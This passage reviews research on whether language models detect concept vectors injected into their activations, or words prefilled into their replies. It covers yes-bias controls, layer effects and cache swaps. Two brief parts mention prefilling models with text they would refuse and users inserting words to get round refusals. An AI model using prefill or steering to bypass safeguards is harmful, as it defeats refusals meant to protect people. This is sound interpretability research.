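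Lederman and Mahowald first took this advantage as evidence that the model has direct access to its state, but they lost confidence in that reading after further tests. The transcript had made the prompt about the other model much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, detection at the early layers fell to about the level for the other model. A short prompt about another model then produced far more "yes" answers than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than the short prompt about Qwen itself. The early layers remain the best candidates for a specific effect, but much of their apparent advantage came from the prompt.

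The transcript result could also mean that the answering model detects a real disturbance in itself but attributes it to whichever party the question names. The experiment does not distinguish this mistake about the source from a simple bias towards yes.

### Noticing without knowing what

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it usually said "apple", which made up more than 85 percent of its wrong guesses at layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 to 6. This is partly because Qwen already favors the word, giving "apple" a probability of 97 percent when asked simply to name a word. But that can't be the whole explanation, because "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent, even though Llama almost never says "apple" when asked to name a word. Wrong guesses in general tended to be common, concrete words.

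Correct names came later in the reply than wrong ones. In Qwen, wrong names appeared after about 12 words, while correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. A grading model that read the replies one word at a time could often tell from the first token whether Qwen was claiming to detect an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried priming the model by replacing its scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Blood.", before asking about an injection. This made the model more likely to name the concept correctly but did not help it detect the injection.

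In their last comparison, they injected the vector only during the prompt, not during the reply. Detection rates stayed about the same, but at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the concept significantly less often than when the injection continued into the reply. The difference was not significant at layers 20 to 40. So at the higher layers, much of the correct naming depends on the vector making the concept's word more likely as the model writes.

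Lederman and Mahowald call the mechanism content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something abnormal and then searches for a plausible explanation of what it is. They compare this with the psychological finding that people invent plausible explanations for their own behaviour. On this account, a model can detect an injection and still misidentify the injected concept, so the concept it names is weak evidence of what it detected.

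The account also changes what another of Sridharan's results means. Sridharan asked models whether they detected a thought about a named word, such as "oceans", while injecting either that word or a very different one, such as "masquerades". In none of the 14 models did the matching vector raise the "yes" score significantly more than the mismatched one. Sridharan took this as evidence against introspection, but a content-agnostic detector would produce the same result because it would respond to either vector.

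It is still unclear whether the content is absent or only hard to retrieve. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out that priming resembles their own method of giving a model a list of possible concepts, from which it can often pick the right one. A model may hold enough information to recognise "blood" but not enough to produce the word unaided. vgel and colleagues also defend measuring changes too small to flip an answer, since a shift that occurs only when a vector is present still shows that something in the model responds to it. This is a reason to measure logits, but matched control questions are still needed.

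### Which sentence received the injection

Another way to avoid yes-bias is to ask a question that a general lean towards yes does not help the model answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They first injected concept vectors into a single sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the logit gap was −3.96. Injecting at layer 0 with a strength of 5 shifted the gap by 3.19 logits, but the same injection shifted it by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 logits on average.

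The apparent success rate at this setting was 97.3 percent, but only because Hahami and colleagues counted any shift above the usual gap as a "yes". The shift of 3.19 raised the gap from −3.96 to −0.77, so on average the model still preferred no. On average, injections at layers 0 and 4 moved the answer towards yes, while those at layer 8 and above moved it slightly towards no. A pull towards zero would not explain the shift towards no, because the already negative gap became more negative. Yes-bias and shrinking gaps both occur, but neither describes every model and layer.

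In the next task, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences and injected a vector into one of them. They supplied the start of the answer and compared the model's scores for the numbers 1 to 10. They tested the injection at all ten positions, so a preference for one position could not raise the average above 10 percent. Llama chose the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time for injections at layer 2, 76 percent at layer 3 and 65 percent at layer 4. At layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance. In a similar test with two sentences, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time at layer 3, but was at chance from layer 15 up.

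Hahami and colleagues explain this by saying that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 increased their attention most to the right sentence. The answer developed slowly. The logit lens gave the right number 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the altered stream drifted back towards its normal course.

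Injection strength may contribute to the contrast between layers. At any given strength, Hahami and colleagues added a vector of the same length at every layer. Activations generally grow in later layers, so the late injections were weaker relative to the activations around them. However, Hahami and colleagues tried strengths of up to 20 in the ten-sentence task, so this difference is less likely to be the whole explanation.

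A follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), extended both tasks to six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. All but the 1-billion-parameter Llama beat chance at their best settings, but they succeeded only within a narrow range of settings. With ten sentences, Llama-8B reached 100 percent at its best layer and strength but averaged only 16.8 percent across all settings. Training on the task raised the smallest model's average from 9.6 to 60.6 percent when the injection layer varied during training, but only to 28.2 percent when it was always layer 3.

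Correctly identifying the sentence with the injection shows that information about the injection reaches the model's answer, which a general bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain. It does not show that the model recognises an alteration, because the model may pick out an unusual sentence for ordinary reasons, and the prompt already states that one sentence contains an injected thought.

### No strict successes in Llama-3.1-405B

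Llama-3.1-405B also had no successes in the 400 trials reported in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), which used Lindsey's strict standard of detection, correct naming and coherence. It gave no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. The main test used layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way up, the relative depth at which Opus 4.1 did best. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed.

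Below a strength of about 11, the model's replies were coherent but did not mention the concept. Above it, the concept appeared in nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps". Claude could name the concept and stay coherent at a range of intermediate strengths. The post tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's later training, though no one has run the same controls on Claude.

Lederman and Mahowald obtained detection rates of at least 25 percent at the best layer in the same model. This is compatible with the post's results, because a model that reports a disturbance but wrongly names the concept as "apple" counts as a detection in their experiment and a failure under the strict standard. The post also tested only two concepts, "love" and capital letters, at layer 70 or higher, in a version of the model with reduced-precision weights. It is good evidence against a general ability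 to detect and name any injected concept two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, but not at lower layers.

### What a test of a layer must include

Before concluding that a model notices injections at some layer, researchers need to weigh its "yes" answers against its false-positive rate. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

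The sensitivity measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of "yes" answers with an injection, F is the share without one, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that says yes in 60 percent of injected trials and 50 percent of normal ones has a d′ of only 0.25, while one that says yes in 20 percent and 1 percent has a d′ of 1.5. But d′ alone cannot rule out yes-bias, because a vector that makes the model favor "yes" on any question raises H without raising F. The experiment must therefore also inject the same vectors during control questions that start with a similar gap between "yes" and "no", including some whose correct answer is yes.

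Ferrara argues that a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a concept vector of the same length, so researchers should adjust its strength until both have the same effect on the output. Lindsey matched only length, which may explain part of the difference between random and concept vectors in Claude.

The injection should end before the question begins, because otherwise it can change both how the model reads the question and the words of its reply. An author of *Latent Introspection* raised this objection to Sridharan's experiments, which kept the vector active throughout. Ferrara adds a second, unaltered model that sees only the text, to check whether the visible output reveals the injection. A test also needs trials in which the prompt introduces the concept, as Singh and colleagues proposed, to distinguish an altered state from one that is merely unusual.

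A fair comparison between layers also requires searching for the best injection strength at each layer, over many concepts, and reporting average results alongside the peak. Finally, when a model fails to report an injection, a classifier trained on its activations can show whether the injection left no trace or left one that the model didn't use. Ferrara found unused traces in open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers about whether their computation had changed were no better than chance, but in the two models where Ferrara trained such a classifier, it identified interventions with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy. Ferrara removed, rescaled, replaced or added noise to activations instead of injecting concepts, and the main comparison of depths began at layer 8, so it missed the first few layers, where Llama-3.1-8B could find the altered sentence.

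## Injection before a word the model did not choose

Most of the experiments so far asked a model whether something had entered its thoughts. Lindsey also ran one whose prompt never raises that possibility. A researcher writes a word into Claude's reply, asks whether Claude meant to say it, and injects a concept to try to change the answer. When this works, Claude treats the injected concept as its own intention.

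### Claiming or disowning the word

As in the sentence-copying experiment, the user asks Claude which word it thinks about when it reads a line, such as the sentence about the clock. Lindsey then prefills a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's whole reply. In the next turn the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude writes this answer itself, in at most 20 tokens.

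Claude usually answers that the word was an accident. If the "bread" vector is on the tokens of the clock sentence, Claude more often claims that it meant the word, and it makes up a reason why bread came to mind. In one of the two transcripts Lindsey prints, Claude gives a plausible reason and stands by it. In the other, where the word is "bread", Claude gives a reason so odd that it then backs away from it.

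Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with injection strengths from 1 to 16. The measure is the apology rate, the share of replies in which Claude disowns the word, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. A reply that claims the word and then retreats doesn't count as an apology, so a low apology rate doesn't mean that Claude holds firmly to its claim. These are the results for Opus 4.1:

| Injected concept | Tokens | Depth | Apology rate |
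|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | high |
| same as the prefilled word | sentence before the word | slightly past the middle | clearly lower |
| a random other word | sentence before the word | slightly past the middle | not lowered as far |
| same as the prefilled word | sentence before the word | two-thirds | no effective reduction |
| same as the prefilled word | question after the word | range of layers | no similar reduction |

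The control with an unrelated concept addresses the bias that made many "yes" answers in the previous section unreliable. If any disturbance made Claude more agreeable, a vector for "volcanoes" would lead it to claim "bread" as readily as a vector for "bread" does. Lindsey also tested how well Claude could copy the sentence under the same injections, to make sure that the vector had not overwritten the text.

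Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey measured each reduction from the lower of two baselines, the rate with no injection and the rate with an unrelated concept injected. Using the lower baseline is cautious, but each figure is also the largest reduction found across many layers and injection strengths.

Claude can easily disown a random word after a sentence about a clock, but it does much worse when the inserted text is plausible. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option that the model normally rejects. When asked whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where it was,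 and never reported an insertion when there was none. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A single prefilled word has almost no style, so in Lindsey's experiment Claude has to rely mostly on how well the word fits.

Models can also disown text for reasons unrelated to their earlier states. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled ten open-weight models with answers the models would normally refuse to give, then asked them Lindsey's question. The models that disowned the answers mostly cited their safety rules, which don't apply to a word like "bread".

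### Why the vector has to come before the word

Claude could answer the user's question by rereading the sentence and working out whether "bread" is a likely response to it. It could also use what it had represented before the word appeared, including its prediction of its own reply. The key-value cache still holds the results of that earlier processing when the user asks the question.

Injecting the "bread" vector on the sentence changes those stored results, but injecting it on the question does not, even though the question is closer to the answer. If the vector simply made Claude more favorable toward the word "bread", it should work at least as well on the question. It doesn't, which suggests that Claude compares the word with something it represented earlier, and that the injection works by changing that earlier representation.

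Lindsey proposes a type of attention head, called a concordance head, as a candidate for this comparison. Its query would represent the word in the reply, and its key would represent the word that Claude was about to say:

match = q(word in the reply) · k(word expected before the reply)

Normally "bread" is a poor match for what Claude expected after the clock sentence, and Claude says it did not intend the word. The injection adds "bread" to the expectation, so the match improves. Lindsey did not trace attention heads that make this comparison in this experiment. He suggests that they would be useful to a model after training as an assistant, because users often insert words into its responses to get round its refusals.

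It is less certain whether the earlier representation should be called an "intention". Lindsey points out that a model can attend to anything in the range from the raw text to a finished plan. The vector might make the clock sentence seem related to bread without changing any of its words. "Bread" would then be a reasonable association with the line, and Claude could claim the word without consulting any plan to say it.

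The two injections differ in the text they fall on as well as in their order. One falls on the sentence that is supposed to have prompted the word, and the other on a question about the word. Injecting the concept into an unrelated remark earlier in the conversation would help show which difference matters. If Claude still claimed the word as its own, the concept would only need to be present before the word. Otherwise, the concept would also have to seem connected to the sentence that is supposed to have prompted the word.

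### Why two-thirds of the way up is too late

The best layer for this effect in Opus 4.1 is slightly past the middle. Injection two-thirds of the way through the model, which worked best for getting it to report injected thoughts, is ineffective here. This is surprising because injection at that depth often led Claude to name the injected concept when it was free to answer the same first turn. Claude can therefore be inclined to say "bread" and still call the word an accident when someone else writes it into Claude's response.

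So Claude probably doesn't check the prediction at the very end of the network. One simple explanation is that the heads that compare the word with the expectation lie between the middle and two-thirds of the network's depth. An injection just past the middle would then reach them, but one at two-thirds would enter above them. The prefilled word can't carry the late injection back to the lower layers either, because its text is the same with or without the injection.

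This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Lindsey's conclusion that Claude uses different mechanisms to name a thought and to check whether its output matches one. It also means that no single layer makes injected content look most like the model's own.

### Exchanging the stored request

An experiment on the open model Llama-3.1-70B gives more direct evidence that a model uses information from earlier positions when it judges its own reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other fixed it, such as "Describe haggis". The model had to answer and then judge whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

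They replaced the cached keys and values of the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair, rather than adding a vector. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. In one direction, the model had freely chosen a food, and the replacement made it look as though the user had asked about haggis. In all eight pairs, making the replacement at one or more of the points tested led the model to conclude wrongly that its answer had been prefilled.

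In the other direction, the model's answer to the open prompt began with prefilled text about haggis. The model normally detected the prefill with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across the five topics. Replacing the stored request lowered this probability to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The stored request now matched the prefilled text, and the model treated the text as its own.

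The late replacement did not change how the model processed the answer, so the model can't have reached its verdict when it first read the prefilled words, for example by storing a signal that they were surprising. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this further by splitting the change made by the replacement into two parts. The part along directions that track surprise and uncertainty did not alter the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

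They interpret the user's tokens as holding the model's intention. But those tokens also hold the request, and a model that only reread "Describe haggis" would also judge an answer about haggis natural. The experiment shows that the model compares its answer with earlier positions when judging it, but not how much of the information at those positions is a plan. Because the experiment replaces one natural state with another, it also avoids the doubt about whether an added vector produces states that would never otherwise occur.

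### Vectors from a model about to speak

Lindsey's vectors may be unusually easy for Claude to mistake for its own intentions, because a vector recorded just before Claude talks about bread may encode a readiness to say the word. A vector made from the word "bread" in the middle of a text might encode less of that readiness.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) supports the first half of this idea. The study varied only the activations used to build a steering vector and kept the injection method the same. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as mentioning coffee, sounding happy or refusing to answer. A trial succeeded if the output showed the intended behaviour and stayed readable.

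Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded in 48 percent of trials on average, compared with 20 percent for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. Vectors averaged over both the prompt and the answer succeeded in 43 percent, so text that contains the behaviour can still yield a strong vector. Ye and colleagues attribute this to positions in the answer where the model is preparing to continue the behaviour. When they removed the direction associated with being about to produce the behaviour, the success rate of these combined vectors fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

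In another 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big", the behaviour ends as soon as the answer appears. Vectors recorded just before the answer again worked far better than vectors from text that included the answer, "small". However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the first kind of vector also comes from a single token, while the second is averaged over the whole text.

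Ye and colleagues measured what the models did but didn't ask them where a concept had come from, so it is only a hypothesis that a model is more likely to mistake a vector for its own intention if the vector was recorded before speech. A direct test would be to build one "bread" vector from the token before a reply and another from the word "bread" in a passage, inject both at the same relative strength on the clock sentence, and compare the apology rates. Experimenters could also ask the model whether the sentence had mentioned bread, since it might mistake the second vector for text more easily.

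How a vector is constructed can also affect other kinds of attribution. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models took a topic to be the user's request when the injected activations came from just before they wrote about it. An ordinary contrastive vector did not have this effect while the output stayed coherent.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the way a vector is built is not enough to make it work. Lindsey built the vectors the same way for every condition, yet they failed when he injected them after the word or two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

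### Telling given words from produced ones without an injection

Models also make mistakes about the source of words when their activations are unaltered. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (July 2026) adapted a human memory test to six versions of Gemma and Llama. The model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received only the first word and supplied the second itself. It then classified the second word as given or self-produced.

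When asked within the same trial whether a word was their own, the models recognised the words they had chosen every time. Their accuracy on words they had been given varied widely, and in one condition Gemma-3-12B got only 48 percent right. Its perfect score on its own words therefore partly reflects a tendency to call words its own.

In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source. Accuracy fell to 66 percent for given words and 48 percent for self-produced ones, an average of 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was higher for given words mostly because the models now tended to call words given. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 for the shorter block and 1.6 for the longer one.

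Telling the models whether they were right brought both accuracies to about 57 percent, but these averages combine opposite changes. On the shorter block, Llama-3.3-70B's d′ rose to 2.3, while Gemma-3-12B's fell to −0.95. A clearly negative d′ means that Gemma distinguished the two kinds of word but gave them the wrong labels, so a model can report the source wrongly even when it has the information.

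The check that Lindsey proposes would be of little use in this test. Whether a model copies a given word or chooses its own, the word matches what it expected to say. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to find out whether the user's message contained one word or two. That message is still in the conversation during the delayed test, but most of the models failed to use it reliably. Lindsey asked about a single word in the next turn, and Claude might be worse at disowning prefilled words after many other exchanges.

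## Injection into an earlier turn, removed before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the key-value cache to separate the injection from the question. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the concept in the second turn. In Lindsey's injected-thought experiment, the vector was still active while Claude read and answered the question.

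### An altered first turn and a clean question

In the first message, the user claims to study the model's internals, explains that half of the trials contain an injected thought, and says that this message and the next one carry a concept. The researchers write the model's reply in advance as a pair of curly brackets. While the model processes these two messages, the researchers add a concept vector at every layer from 21 to 42 of 64, and the software caches the resulting keys and values. They then remove the vector and add a second user message, in which the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They write the opening of the answer, "The answer is", and record the probability that the next word is "yes".

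The nine concepts were cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. For each concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extracted ten principal-component vectors using different random seeds, and their main figures are averages over all these vectors.

The model can't reach a correct answer by noticing odd output of its own, because it writes nothing while the vector is present and the conversation text is identical with and without the injection. The vector also can't directly affect the answer, because it is removed before the question. Any difference in the answer has to come from the cached keys and values of the first turn.

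An injection removed before the question may still slightly change how the model reads the question, because the question's tokens attend to the altered turn. Ferrara treats removal as a guarantee against this. Ferrara compared interventions that continued during the question with ones that ended before it, and two 7-billion-parameter models were at chance in both cases. The comparison is weak evidence about this experiment because it used only 10 or 12 pairs of trials per condition and no concept vectors.

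### What the added document changes

With the basic prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Someone sampling replies would see a denial of the injection almost every time and would need thousands of samples to notice the increase.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message that explains how the cache gives later tokens access to earlier internal states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. The document increased the injection's effect from about 0.4 to 4.4 logits, which a change in the baseline probability of "yes" alone would not explain.

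The document also makes the first message much longer, so many more tokens carry the vector. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post by Pearson-Vogel, who blogs as vgel, compared the document with filler text of the same length, using a single "cat" vector. The last column converts the published probabilities into logits.

| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
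|---|---|---|---|
| basic prompt | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| with introspection document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| with filler of equal length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

vgel concluded that the document works through its content, because the filler leaves "yes" at only 4 percent. In logits, however, the filler allowed the injection to shift the answer at least as far, from a much lower starting point. The number of tokens that carry the vector may therefore account for much of the shift, while the document's content makes the model readier to say yes in the first place. This comparison rests on one vector, and would need repeating with several documents of different lengths.

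### Noise and uncertain questions

To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length at each layer. Over 16 prompts, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. One prompt was an exception, where random vectors raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. The direction of the vector clearly matters. But random vectors tend to disturb a model less than concept vectors of the same length, so the model might still report a meaningless vector that disturbed it as much as a concept vector does.

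The control questions with obvious answers are weak evidence against a general bias towards "yes", because the model answers them so confidently that a bias could barely change the probabilities. Six ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative. Their probability of "yes" moved by at most 8 percentage points. If each began near 50 percent, an increase of 4.4 logits would have raised it to about 99 percent.

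A uniform pull of the gap between "yes" and "no" towards zero does not fit the results either. On the injection question with the document, the gap shrank by more than 90 percent, from −4.8 to −0.4 logits. In vgel's tests, questions with an obvious "no" answer started with a "yes" probability of 0.001 percent, a gap of about −11.5 logits. Shrinking that gap by the same fraction would have raised the probability of "yes" to about 27 percent, but it did not rise nearly that much.

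The remaining difficulty is that under several prompts, though not with the introspection document, answers to the four questions the model often gets wrong shifted more than answers to the injection question. Injection may particularly affect answers the model is unsure about. Four questions are too few to settle this, especially since one of them, whether the model can remember previous conversations, is about the model itself.

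### A false account of the intervention

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined different descriptions of the intervention with different documents to make 24 prompts. In some, they truthfully told the model that the researcher had injected a concept into its activations. In others, they falsely told it that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. They also used a vague description, which mentioned only something that makes a concept "more salient", and a poetic one about echoes. The model received either no document or one of five: the introspection document, filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, or a history of introspection in psychology.

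They measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and "no" without one, so 50 percent is chance.

| Description given to the model | No document | Introspection document | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| activations changed (true) | 50% | 70% | at most 57% |
| weights changed (false) | about 52% | 84% | at most 61% |
| a concept is more salient | 68% | 72–84% | 72–84% |

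The false account worked at least as well as the true one. Qwen tends to say yes to whichever intervention it is asked about, so its "yes" doesn't show which kind took place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also conclude that the model cannot determine what they did to it. However, they never asked it to choose between changed activations and changed weights, which might expose a difference that separate yes-or-no questions miss.

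The vague description with filler text produced the highest accuracy in the experiment, 84.0 percent. In that condition, the model was asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient "right now". A model could truthfully answer yes because the injected concept was prominent, without recognising that anyone had injected it. It could also answer yes about a concept the user had discussed at length, so this result is the least useful for judging whether the model recognises the source.

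Prompts can also reverse the effect. With the true description and the poetic document, the probability of a yes answer was 47 percent without injection, and injection lowered it.

vgel also tried a real change of weights. A version of Qwen fine-tuned to write insecure code processed the first turn, and the original model then took over the cache and answered the question. With the introspection document, this raised the probability of reporting an injected thought from 0.8 to 6.0 percent. In the later paper's larger test, though, the same swap moved ambiguous control questions by an average of 11.9 points and the questions about an intervention by only 0.8. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore don't count it as detection.

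A false statement about the location of the injection reduced detection more clearly. vgel told the model that the concept lay only between the brackets in its reply, when the vector covered both messages. The probability of "yes" under the "cat" injection fell from 53 to 22 percent, even though the false statement had raised it slightly in trials without an injection. Perhaps the model attends mainly to the place named in the prompt, and the few tokens at the brackets hold less evidence than the long message before them. Since vgel tested only one wording with one vector, the fall could also be another case of sensitivity to the prompt.

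### Choosing the concept from a list

vgel and colleagues report that Qwen could not name the injected concept unaided. In the blog post, vgel started the model's answer with a claim to detect a thought and left the model to name the thought. The probability of "cat", the injected concept, peaked at only about half a percent across layers. The injection mostly raised the probability of words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", which come from the text where the vector was injected. vgel suspects that the model has trouble separating the injected concept from that text.

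A list made the task easier. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked which of nine numbered concepts they had injected, shuffled the order between repetitions, and read the probabilities of the digits. They summarised the results with mutual information, which measures in bits how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept:

I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers inject concept i and the model chooses concept j, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the choices are independent of the injections, every fraction equals 1 and the total is zero. If the model always chooses correctly, the total is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

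The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, about as much information as narrowing nine equally likely concepts to three. With the true description of the intervention, the result was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the introspection document. A disturbance without content could not produce these results. A tendency to say the injected word could not produce them either, because the answer is a digit whose meaning changes with each shuffle.

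Accuracy varied widely by concept. Under the best prompt, the model chose "programming" correctly 99.9 percent of the time, "death" 89 percent and "truth" 86 percent, but never identified cats or bread. With the true description and the introspection document, it chose "programming" or "truth" three-quarters of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. The model could therefore hardly ever pick "cat" from a list, although it often answered "yes" when the "cat" vector was injected in vgel's test. vgel and colleagues also chose the nine concepts partly for how well the model detected them, so it may detect other concepts less well on the yes-or-no question.

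Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that such a test shows only that the effects of steering persist. If the cached first turn still represents death, "death" may be the best match on the list, and the model can give the right number without noticing that anything unusual happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their results support the distinction between identifying the concept and detecting the injection. With the prompt that gave the most information about the concept, the model was at chance on whether there had been an injection. Across the 24 prompts, a higher probability of "yes" under injection tended to go with more information about the concept (a correlation of 0.68), but that probability doesn't account for false positives.

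An injection can leave a lasting trace even in an untrained model, because attention carries the disturbance forward to later tokens. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected strong random vectors into one sentence in a list of nine, using networks with random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations at a later token that had received no vector. It was right 31.5 percent of the time just after the list and 21.5 percent after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11 percent for guessing.

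Training adds the ability to use the trace. Rubin and colleagues tracked this ability in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its weights from many stages of training. Early in training, a classifier found the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. These results are for injections at the lowest layer. When the researchers injected at layer 6 instead, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

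### A "yes" that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answer through Qwen's layers. Although the injection ended at layer 42, it did not raise the probability of "yes" until about layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent under injection. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept followed a similar course, peaking at layers 61 and 62.

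A high "yes" in these layers can be a false positive. vgel saw one rise at layers 46 to 52 and another from layer 52 to about 60. The first appeared only with a strong injection and the long prompt, but the second also appeared, more weakly, in trials without an injection. Anyone who reads answers from intermediate layers therefore has to measure false positives there, as with the model's output answers.

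Even so, a model can deny an injection when a trace of it is clear a few layers before the output. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar drop in the late layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, in trials where the models denied an injection. Ferrara found that a trace can even become easier to read in higher layers. Classifiers made some errors when reading activations at the altered layer, but none on 48 test cases when reading them several layers higher, while the models' answers remained at chance.

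Why the signal fades is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from human feedback training not to claim unusual abilities, may have learned from ordinary text that AI assistants don't introspect, or may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations.

The choice of injection layers also matters, because the layers that best reveal an injection differ from those that best convey its content. vgel searched for the range that drew the most "yes" answers to the "cat" injection and settled on layers 18 to 33. With the introspection document, "yes" rose to 89 percent for cats and 73 percent for bread, which was not used in the search. But when vgel injected the same vectors at these layers and asked the model what it was thinking about, it no longer mentioned cats or bread, though it had talked about them readily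 with injection at layers 21 to 42.

### Conflicting results from larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger models, with three random seeds. These are the accuracies with the true description of the intervention:

| Model | Injected layers | Strength | No document | Introspection document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21–42 of 64 | 20 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
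| Qwen2.5-72B | 26–53 of 80 | 10 | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26–53 of 80 | 2.5 | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Any of the documents helped Qwen2.5-72B, including the one about gardening, so the explanation of introspection was not essential. Its highest accuracy, 96.6 percent, came from combining the poetic document with the false account of changed weights, so the larger Qwen model also confirmed an intervention that had not taken place. Singh and colleagues could not get the same model to detect injections in their setup, which may reflect how much detection depends on the prompt.

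Llama-3.3-70B did well without a document and badly with the one that had helped Qwen. With the document, it reported an injection in 97 percent of trials where there was none, and in about 73 percent of trials where there was one, judging from the accuracy figure. Without the document, injection raised "yes" answers by 50 percentage points. Injection therefore moved Llama away from whichever answer the prompt favoured, as it would if it pulled the model's preference between the two answers towards zero, although the control questions did not show a comparable effect.

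The signal faded in the final layers of all three models. But the two larger models gave less information about which concept was present (at most 1.19 bits in Qwen and 0.92 in Llama), and neither showed a significant link between that information and the probability of "yes".

### No condition with the concept in the text

None of the 24 prompts put the concept in the earlier text instead of injecting it. The researchers could do this by filling the first turn with talk of bread, leaving out the vector, and asking the same question. If that made "yes" more likely by as much as injection does, the model would be responding to a prominent concept, whatever its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues state that they did not test this.

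The closest existing case is Lederman and Mahowald's priming test, which put the concept's word into the model's own earlier reply. When there was no injection, neither of their models reported one. So a single stray word in the text is not enough to be mistaken for an injected thought, at least in those models. But Singh and colleagues found that prompts that push harder towards a concept often do lead open models to report an injection.

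Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that failing such a test would not prove that a model lacks access to its internal state. Text changes the activations too, so the model might detect a real change and be mistaken only about its source.

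## A trained detector tested on different kinds of vector

An untrained model may miss an injection because it has no usable evidence of it, or because it never learned to report injections. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named only about a fifth of injected thoughts at its best setting, and several open models denied injections whose traces were clear a few layers before the output. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models on the task itself, which largely rules out the second explanation. They then varied how they built the vectors to see which ones the trained models still detected.

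### Seven models, one recipe

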